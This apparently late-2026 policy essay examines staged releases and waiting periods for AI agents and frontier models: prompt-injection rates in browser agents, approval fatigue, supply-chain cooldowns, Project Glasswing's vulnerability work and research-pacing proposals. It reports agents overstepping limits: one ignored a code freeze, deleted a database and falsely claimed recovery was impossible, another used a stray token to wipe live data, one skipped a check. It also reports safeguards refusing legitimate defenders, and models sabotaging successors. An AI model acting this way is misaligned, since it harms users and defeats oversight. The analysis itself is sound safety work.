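| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker combining known techniques, with 100 attempts per environment | 7.6 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the pilot's safeguards | 1.4 per cent, for the same model |
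| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 16.7 per cent, for Opus 4.5 with November's safeguards | 0 to 0.3 per cent, for newer models |

During the pilot, users chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked before buying, publishing or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked financial sites. The attack tests used an optional autonomous mode with fewer of these checks, so the 11.2 per cent probably overstates the risk to people who kept the normal settings. Willison (2025) still called it "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent without complete protection could be a good idea.

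Before the November expansion, Anthropic trained its models on simulated web pages containing hidden instructions. It also improved its classifiers, the programs that scan incoming text for attacks. For the general release, it added another classifier, which compares each action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't match. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, this check now replaces the user's approval of individual actions, unless the user turns it off. Because Anthropic widened access and loosened the approval rule at the same time, it will be harder to tell which change is responsible if harm increases.

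The percentages in the table don't form a single downward trend, because Anthropic kept making the test harder. Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 let through 1.4 per cent of attacks in that month's test and 16.7 per cent in the later one. Anyone who took the first figure as the risk from a skilled attacker would have underestimated it by a factor of about 12. The newest figures could understate the risk by just as much, and Anthropic calls prompt injection "a moving target".

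The number of victims can also rise while the success rate of attacks falls. Suppose each user meets one serious attack a year. With 1,000 users and a success rate of 11.2 per cent, about 112 attacks would succeed. With a million users and a rate of 0.3 per cent, about 3,000 would. Each time the number of users doubles, the success rate has to at least halve to keep the total from rising.

It is hard to say how much the pilot's users contributed to the improvement. Anthropic trains against attacks collected from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use, but it doesn't say how many came from each. It has not reported any real attack on a pilot user in its three announcements. Even if no such attacks occurred, that would be weak evidence of safety, since attackers had little reason to target an extension with 1,000 users. The small first group probably did more to limit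 possible harm than to reveal new attacks. Most of the progress seems to have come from what Anthropic built and tested in the meantime.

### OpenAI and Google kept more of the approvals

OpenAI widened access faster. In July 2025 it opened ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, to subscribers on three paid plans at once. The agent worked on its own virtual computer and, according to OpenAI, asked permission before actions with serious consequences. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) adds that the agent's tool for running code had limited network access. The launch was less abrupt than it looks, because OpenAI had already tried some of these controls in a research preview of Operator, an earlier browser agent.

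That October, OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with an agent that works inside the user's browsing session. Security researchers soon showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could change the agent's behaviour (Fortune, 2025). In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated system that searches for such attacks so that the company can block them before criminals use them. The company also wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If that is right, waiting for a solution before releasing a browser agent would mean never releasing it. Developers can wait for a particular defence, but after that they have to rely on limiting what a successful attack can do.

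Google's approach was closer to an ordinary staged rollout. In January 2026 it launched "auto browse", a preview feature that carries out tasks in Chrome, for paying subscribers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By that summer, another Google agent, Spark, could use people's logged-in accounts and saved passwords in Chrome, starting in the United States. Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* says that Spark hands the task back to the user for sensitive actions such as payments. This order seems sensible because Google let the agent reach more accounts while keeping a person in charge of the actions hardest to undo.

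### Do people read what they approve?

Users mostly don't catch an agent's dangerous commands, at least when they approve commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company replace one request with an obviously dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. The testers rejected only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

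In "auto mode", a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. It blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6 per cent.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. But the difference is so large that it probably wouldn't disappear in real use. Asking people fewer, larger questions may make better use of their attention. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time.

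Anthropic introduced auto mode in stages. In March 2026 it released a research preview to customers on the Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can't affect anything important. In August, auto mode became the default for most individual and Team subscribers. Enterprise customers had more time so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic still recommends that people check Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

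### Two deleted databases

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of an app that SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code, and repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters. A code freeze is a kind of waiting period, but this one was only an instruction, and nothing in Replit's system prevented the agent from making changes.

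The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

The underlying fault was that the app used one database for both testing and live use. Releasing the agent a few months later would have helped only if somebody had fixed this in the meantime. Releasing it to a smaller group first would have put fewer customers at risk, and one loss might have been enough to expose the problem, since Replit announced a remedy within 72 hours. But a customer would still have lost a database. Separate databases, Replit's main remedy, would have prevented the loss.

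Replit now lets the agent edit only the test database. But when the user publishes the app, Replit applies any changes in the test database's structure to the live one. If the agent deletes a table during testing and the user publishes without noticing, the live table would presumably disappear too. The separation gives the user a chance to catch the mistake before it affects the live database.

The second deletion affected PocketOS, whose software runs bookings for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. The agent searched for another way in and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company,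 Railway. The volume contained the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands that the user had not requested, but, as in the Replit case, the written rule did not stop it. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt what it could from payment records and emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

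Railway already had a waiting period that would have prevented almost all of this. When a user deleted a volume through its website, Railway kept the data for 48 hours so that the user could undo the deletion. But the agent had used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately, as Abdelwahab acknowledges on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to that interface. Crane contacted the company's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough.

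Here the useful wait came before the irreversible action, not before the agent's release. It only had to last longer than it takes people to notice the deletion, which is usually very short when a live database disappears. A 48-hour delay wouldn't prevent a deletion that nobody notices for a month, and a delay can't help with actions that must happen immediately, such as sending an urgent email.

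PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and, according to Crane, had no warning that it could also delete data. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered a way to limit a token's powers. Crane says it didn't, while Abdelwahab says it had narrower tokens but didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens work only in a particular project or environment, but within it, a token that can manage web addresses can also delete volumes. A token restricted to the test environment would have protected the live database, but one that managed the live service's web addresses might not have.

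A longer trial of Opus 4.6 would probably not have exposed the danger, which depended on a stray token at one company and a missing safeguard at another. A smaller first group would have been less likely to include PocketOS, but being left out would have protected PocketOS only until the general release.

Other cases are less clear. In December 2025, an Amazon service that tracks customers' cloud spending went down for 13 hours in part of China. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) relays a report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Kiro normally needed approval from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were unusually broad. Amazon disputes the report and blames a wrongly configured access role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any tool. Amazon's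 explanation also points to permissions rather than the timing of Kiro's release.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. The count can't show how common the damage is without the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

Victims can't count on recovering what an agent deletes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

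### Waits for what agents install

An agent can install new software on its own. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a bug and leaves it running. The agent installs the project's packages, runs the tests, edits the code and presents the result an hour later. If a malicious version of one of those packages was released that morning, the malware has already run, with access to any passwords the agent could reach. The programmer might review every line the agent changed without seeing the package.

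Checking each action may not stop an agent from installing a compromised package, because installing a project's packages is normal. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, lets the agent install packages that the project already lists. A cooldown in the package manager is a better defence because it applies whether a person or an agent runs the command.

But an agent might also turn the cooldown off. If the only suitable version of a package is too new to install, removing the restriction could look like a reasonable way to finish the task. In a similar case among Anthropic's examples of bad agent behaviour, a release failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. To prevent this, a company can set the delay on an internal copy of the registry, where the agent has no permission to change it. A developer quoted in InfoQ's report on VS Code described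 a workplace that does this with a six-day wait.

Editor extensions carry a similar risk because they run on the developer's own machine. Since June 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, has waited two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension. InfoQ's *VS Code 1.123 Adds Two-Hour Extension Update Delay* (2026) reports that many users thought this too short. The attacks on npm and PyPI suggest they were right. The malicious releases of axios, telnyx and, in March, LiteLLM stayed available for more than two hours, although LiteLLM's October release did not. Microsoft might act faster on its own marketplace, but two hours leaves little time for a person to confirm what a scanner has found. Since version 1.125, users and administrators can set a longer delay.

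The delay doesn't apply to extensions from "trusted publishers", which include Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI. InfoQ calls this strange, since an attacker would gain most by taking over a publisher with a huge number of users. One argument for the exemption is that large publishers may have better security and sometimes need to send out urgent fixes. But the exemption also covers coding agents such as GitHub Copilot, which can read and change a developer's files. Letting these publishers skip the delay only for security fixes would be safer.

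People can also bypass the delay by pressing the "Update" button (The Hacker News, 2026), and it doesn't cover first-time installations. Other editors may not have the setting. In *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*, a user asks for it in Cursor, the VS Code-based editor that PocketOS was using.

Agents can also download skills, which are files of instructions for particular tasks. Railway's skills, for example, explain what an agent should check before putting an app online and which commands to use. A skill can be dangerous without containing malicious code. An attacker could add a plain English sentence telling the agent to copy passwords to another website, and a malware scanner might miss it. A package manager's cooldown doesn't help either if the agent downloads the skill as an ordinary file. A team can create its own waiting period by keeping a reviewed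 copy of each skill, letting agents read only that copy, and updating it only after somebody has read the changes.

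## What does a delay buy when the danger is misuse?

When the danger is misuse, a delay allows time to repair the systems that attackers would target and to build safeguards against dangerous requests. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, defenders found thousands of security flaws within weeks but repaired them much more slowly. A delay loses most of its value once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

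A month of trouble-free use by trusted companies would be no evidence that a model is safe to give to everyone, because a misused model may be working exactly as intended. The value of a delay depends on whether defenders finish their repairs before attackers get an equally good model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

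By then Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers had repaired both by the time Anthropic described them. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that can later prove what the company knew without revealing it now.

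Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are the clearest success. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that an earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that the first search with Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla's team had been practising with AI models since February, which may have contributed, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

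Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of these bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, so a well-funded attacker could already have found some of them. Mythos Preview's contribution was to find them faster, and the repaired flaws stay repaired whatever model attackers get next.

Access to models of this class widened over the following six months:

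| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations have access to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, which must first meet its security requirements |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5, which passes cybersecurity and biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic also releases Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | The US government makes Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
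| 1 July | Both models return |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocked requests |

The public waited nine weeks from the announcement for the first Mythos-class model on general release, as *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) describes it. Dario Amodei later put the wait at four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He may have been counting from before the announcement, since some partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then.

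The June release came sooner than Anthropic's own statements suggested. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It released Fable 5 a week later using a blunter method, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. When someone asks about a blocked subject, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This let the public use the new model's other abilities while the dangerous ones were still withheld, but a hospital's security team outside the programme still got only the weaker model's help on blocked subjects.

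### Over 10,000 flaws found, 97 confirmed repairs

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the limit on progress used to be finding flaws and was now verifying, disclosing and repairing them.

This backlog was large in open-source software. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports 6,202 suspected high or critical flaws in over 1,000 projects. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real and rated 1,094 of those high or critical. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects, but six and a half weeks after the launch only 97 of those flaws, about 6 per cent, had a confirmed repair.

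This snapshot probably makes the programme look worse than it was, because some maintainers may have received their reports only days earlier. But it does show that Firefox is unusual. Mozilla controls Firefox's code, employs people to repair it and can send the new version to users automatically. A volunteer who maintains a small library may get several reports at once, and after the library is fixed, every product that includes it has to update too.

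Finding flaws faster than people can repair them creates a risk, because a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is worth stealing. Anthropic's security requirements for new partners reduce that risk. In June, Anthropic also said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, repairing them and deploying the repairs.

### A race between repair and attack

Landolt and colleagues work out how long defenders should have the AI model to themselves by treating the problem as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker.

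The laboratory moves first and chooses a window of *W* weeks. During the window, the defender has the new AI model and the attacker has only the previous one. If *W* is zero, both get the new model at the same time. The laboratory can also choose an embargo, in which neither gets it.

The defender and attacker then race for 48 weekly rounds. In each round, each can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it. Users then install it at a steady rate, and all of them have it after nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of it), and can then attack every week. Once a repair is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by working backwards from the repair. Each attack does damage in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the repair.

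An attempt may fail, and the chance of success depends on the step and on which AI model the player has. Landolt and colleagues calculate the best play for both sides by starting at the last round and working backwards. They repeat this for every possible window, and the laboratory chooses the one with the highest payoff:

payoff = defender's welfare − *c* × *W*

The defender's welfare is a negative number that combines the damage from attacks with a small penalty for each action the defender takes. The laboratory loses *c* by holding the model back for one week.

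The success rates explain why giving everybody a better tool doesn't help the defender much. If a step succeeds with probability *κ* each week, it takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. With Opus 4.6, the attacker has a 22 per cent chance of finding the flaw each week and then a 14 per cent chance of writing the exploit, so the two steps take 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks. The same calculation for one flaw, ignoring the route through a published repair, gives these averages:

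| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready after | Defender ships a repair after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Mythos Preview saves the defender about three weeks and the attacker more than four and a half. Much of the attacker's gain comes from writing exploits, where the estimated success rate almost doubles. In this game, a better model doesn't make users install a repair sooner. Even a defender who ships first has to wait nine weeks for users to install the repair, and an attacker who is ready by then can do damage throughout.

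For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to repair, the best waiting period is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. It lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. The defender's welfare improves by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on one unrepaired flaw. The laboratory loses 1.2 units from the delay.

With one flaw, the median best window for early access is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates in 150 simulations. Early access beat the alternatives in 95 per cent of them, and most of the best windows were between 9 and 15 weeks. The best window is probably longer with two flaws because each side can work on only one at a time.

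These are useful but modest gains. Even with the best window for two flaws, about four-fifths of the attacks still happen.

### How firm is the figure of 24 weeks?

The argument for giving defenders a head start is much stronger than the argument for any particular number of weeks. Landolt and colleagues accept this, writing that their calibration identifies a beneficial strategy "rather than a precise duration".

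A panel of five AI personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, estimated the success rates from test results and developers' documents. Nobody has measured the rates. All five personas ran on the same model, GPT-5.1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with separate experience. The 150 simulations varied the rates only as much as the personas disagreed, so they would not reveal an error that GPT-5.1 made in the same direction in all five roles.

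The penalty assigned to delay isn't based on measurement either. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and picked 0.05 because at that value the laboratory has a real choice to make. As the penalty rises, the best window shrinks in steps and eventually disappears. The 24-week window therefore depends on one reasonable value for the penalty and is not evidence of how large the penalty should be.

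The game also models at most three flaws, while Glasswing's partners found thousands. No one can safely scale up its answer, because a large company can work on many flaws at once. A single defender represents every organisation with something to protect, so the game leaves out the difference between a Glasswing partner and everybody else. The defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which makes it look stronger than real defenders are.

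Anthropic's nine-week wait looks short compared with either estimate, but Fable 5's block on cybersecurity questions complicates the comparison. If the block worked, attackers did not gain Mythos Preview's hacking ability on 9 June, and defenders kept their head start. The game does not include such safeguards, which Landolt and colleagues leave for future work.

The most doubtful assumption is that attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory releases the model, since they may be able to catch up without waiting for that laboratory.

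### What if attackers can get another model?

Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A government or a rich criminal group might steal the model's weights, train its own model on the answers of a model it can use, or buy access through a middleman. It might also wait for a rival laboratory to publish a comparable model.

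That wait is getting shorter. Commey cites a July 2026 assessment by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On its cyber tests, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Counting from 7 April, the newer gap would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November. A 24-week window would have run until 22 September, so the advantage it was meant to protect might have ended before the window did.

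This is a rough guide, because a model can match another on a test and still be worse at breaking into a real company, and some open models need more computing hardware than most attackers have. In June, Anthropic made a slower forecast, that many other companies would have models in the same class in 6 to 12 months. It also warned that those companies might release theirs without safeguards, so when the window ends may depend on the least careful developer.

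Commey's model also gives a formula for the chance that early access works. Suppose that selected defenders put protection in place at an average rate of *μ* per year, and that attackers get a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year. The chance that a typical defender finishes before attackers have a substitute, and before a window of *τ* years closes, is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

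In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take 4.8 months on average and attackers take about 12.6. The table compares this baseline with a case in which attackers take 5.5 months, the middle of the UK institute's range.

| Length of the window | Chance of success if attackers take 12.6 months | Chance of success if attackers take 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 weeks | 33 per cent | 30 per cent |
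| 24 weeks | 58 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 1 year | 70 per cent | 53 per cent |
| No end date | 72 per cent | 53 per cent |

With a nine-week delay, faster attackers make little difference because most defenders don't finish in time regardless. Extending the delay helps a good deal at first, but hardly at all once attackers have a substitute for the delayed model.

Quicker repairs can help as much as a longer wait. If defenders took 2.4 months instead of 4.8, a nine-week window would succeed 54 per cent of the time in the baseline case, almost as often as a 24-week window with the slower defenders. Landolt and colleagues found something similar using a game, in which the success rates for writing and testing repairs affected the damage more than any other success rates did. Of 1,596 reported flaws, 97 were confirmed as repaired, so paying for more of the maintainers' time might have helped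 as much as several extra weeks of secrecy.

### Who does the delay shut out?

A delay can also hurt defenders who don't get early access. A small hospital probably can't steal a model or train a copy, so it waits for the public release while a capable attacker gets a substitute some other way. Under Commey's assumptions, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. In the baseline case, after a year of restriction, a sophisticated attacker has a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute, compared with 50 per cent for an ordinary defender.

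Unskilled attackers, by contrast, have little chance of getting a substitute for the model, so a delay holds them back almost completely, and an unrestricted release would give them nearly its full benefit. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the main worry is a large number of amateurs than when it is a few governments.

In the baseline case of Commey's model, giving selected defenders early access to the AI model produces the best result, narrowly ahead of publishing the weights immediately with safeguards. The best early-access window is 1.72 years, but this is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so it shouldn't be taken as a recommendation. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent and early access for defenders in 31 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions and are not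 probabilities, but they do show that reasonable people could reach different answers by starting from different assumptions.

In July 2026, safeguards on commercial AI models hindered the security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent had broken into parts of the company's systems, and the team wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions. The team first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, according to Commey's summary of the company's account.

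The intruder was an internal OpenAI research model being tested with reduced safeguards, so the case doesn't show that publishing models more freely would have prevented the attack. But it shows that a block on dangerous requests can deny defenders help when they most need it. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards and having an approved model ready to run in-house.

Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by admitting more people. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had about 200 participants even after the June expansion. The three access levels it opened in October should help. They also change the purpose of the wait, because access now depends on who someone is and what work they do, and there is no date on which everyone gets the same model.

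A laboratory's own interests could shorten or lengthen a delay. Landolt and colleagues warn that a laboratory may end a delay too early, since it loses sales while others get most of the security. Commey points out that restricting access can also be profitable, because it protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent. Both pressures are plausible, and a company can face them at the same time.

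### Thirty days for the government

The US federal government can also be an early user. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Thirty days is long enough for testers to learn whether a model can carry out a serious attack, but too short for most repairs. In Landolt and colleagues' game, a defender with Mythos Preview has less than a 4 per cent chance of shipping a repair within four weeks, because the first three steps would all have to succeed at the first attempt. The delay would therefore give the government a warning, and perhaps time to protect a few of its most important systems, but other defenders would need a programme like Glasswing as well as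 the delay.

The framework also depends on what the government can do with a bad result. Amodei wanted the order to go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days. Lawfare describes the overall result as licensing in practice.

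A planned wait before release would have been less disruptive than a withdrawal afterwards, because nobody would yet have built anything on the model. But The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing in November to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders can't judge what the 30 days achieve.

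### Anthropic's hold in November

Anthropic delayed some launches as part of a pause on general releases of frontier models, which Amodei disclosed on 30 November 2026. The company paused because its misuse classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" it thinks more capable models require, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

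Some reports confused the hold on releases with a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next generation of models. Constantin (2026) distinguishes the two in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The hold has no fixed length and lasts until the classifiers improve. It is also separate from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in AI research.

Better classifiers are hard to build because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 from attackers, along with about 10,000 innocent ones. An attacker can also rephrase a request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts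 would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can block more attacks by making the classifier stricter, but it will then also block more security teams, as happened to Hugging Face.

OpenAI has also linked its pace to its safeguards. In August 2026 it had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety rules. In response, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans for stronger monitoring, security and alignment research.

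Ending a hold when the safeguards are ready makes more sense than choosing a date, because a 60-day wait does nothing if the classifier hasn't improved by the end. The weakness is that Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it, while losing sales every week the hold continues. Outside examiners could make that decision easier to trust. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, which might let them check the classifiers before the hold ends. They would need to know the standard in advance and be free to say publicly if Anthropic released a model without meeting it.

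## Should a new model wait before it helps build the next one?

Making labs wait 60 days before a new model can help build its successor would probably delay the most powerful AI by months, not years, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. The wait may be more useful as time to examine each new model, if someone does examine it and can stop its use.

### The first users are inside the lab

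A lab can use a model internally as soon as training ends, while the public may wait months for it or never get it. Much of that internal use now goes toward building the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff once used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into place by hand. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. If this continues, it could lead to full recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and trains its successor without human help, though no model can do that yet.

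AI is already speeding up the research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Constantin, Anthropic said that autumn that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

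A faulty research model could pass its faults on to later models, as well as mislead its users as a faulty chatbot can. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Patel (2026) worries that a model could corrupt its successors' training data or leave security holes in the sandboxes, the sealed-off systems where labs run models they don't yet trust. A staged public rollout would come too late to prevent this, because the damage could happen before the model's public release.

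### What Amodei proposed

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for labs to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The sequel, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a federal law, one of which is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei says that AI has helped to build AI for years in ordinary ways, such as writing code to filter training data. A law that banned all such help would ban normal engineering, and a law that banned only full recursive self-improvement might apply too late. The waiting period is a compromise that lets a new model help with research, but only after a delay.

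The table compares the proposed law with the rule Anthropic has adopted for itself. The wording comes from passages quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and the exemption for safety work comes from Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

| | Proposed law | Anthropic's own rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which models have to wait | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier |
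| Forbidden use | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models | Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models |
| Safety and security work | Not forbidden, unless it also enhances capabilities | Allowed |
| Length | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could increase substantially | 14 days after training |
| Status | Proposal to Congress | Voluntary experiment, which Anthropic may lengthen |

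Both versions leave some difficult decisions to whoever enforces them. Under the proposed law, somebody has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last one, and a lab might avoid the wait by making many small improvements instead of one large one. Anthropic's version covers smaller improvements but depends on the purpose of the research. Suppose a new model finds a way for Anthropic's chips to do arithmetic faster. Amodei lists this kind of work among the mundane uses of AI, but it would also let Anthropic train a more capable successor for the same money.

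Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. According to the same report, Amodei thinks even a short wait is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic had previously delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

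### Six more weeks before training starts

Anthropic has separately postponed pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. The company wants the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work had not gone well enough by January.

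Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

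Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the forecasting group AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland considers this estimate slightly too low.

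These views are compatible. Anthropic could lose its place in the race by waiting six weeks. But its researchers keep working in the meantime, and whatever they learn before January can go into the training run when it starts. The delay probably improves security more than it slows AI progress. Nobody can take back stolen weights, so it makes sense to improve the protection before the model exists.

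### Why a 60-day wait costs much less than 60 days

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed wait in the AI Futures Project's model. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people at almost everything, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The 126-day delay is only about twice the length of one wait, even though the rule would apply to one new model after another. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

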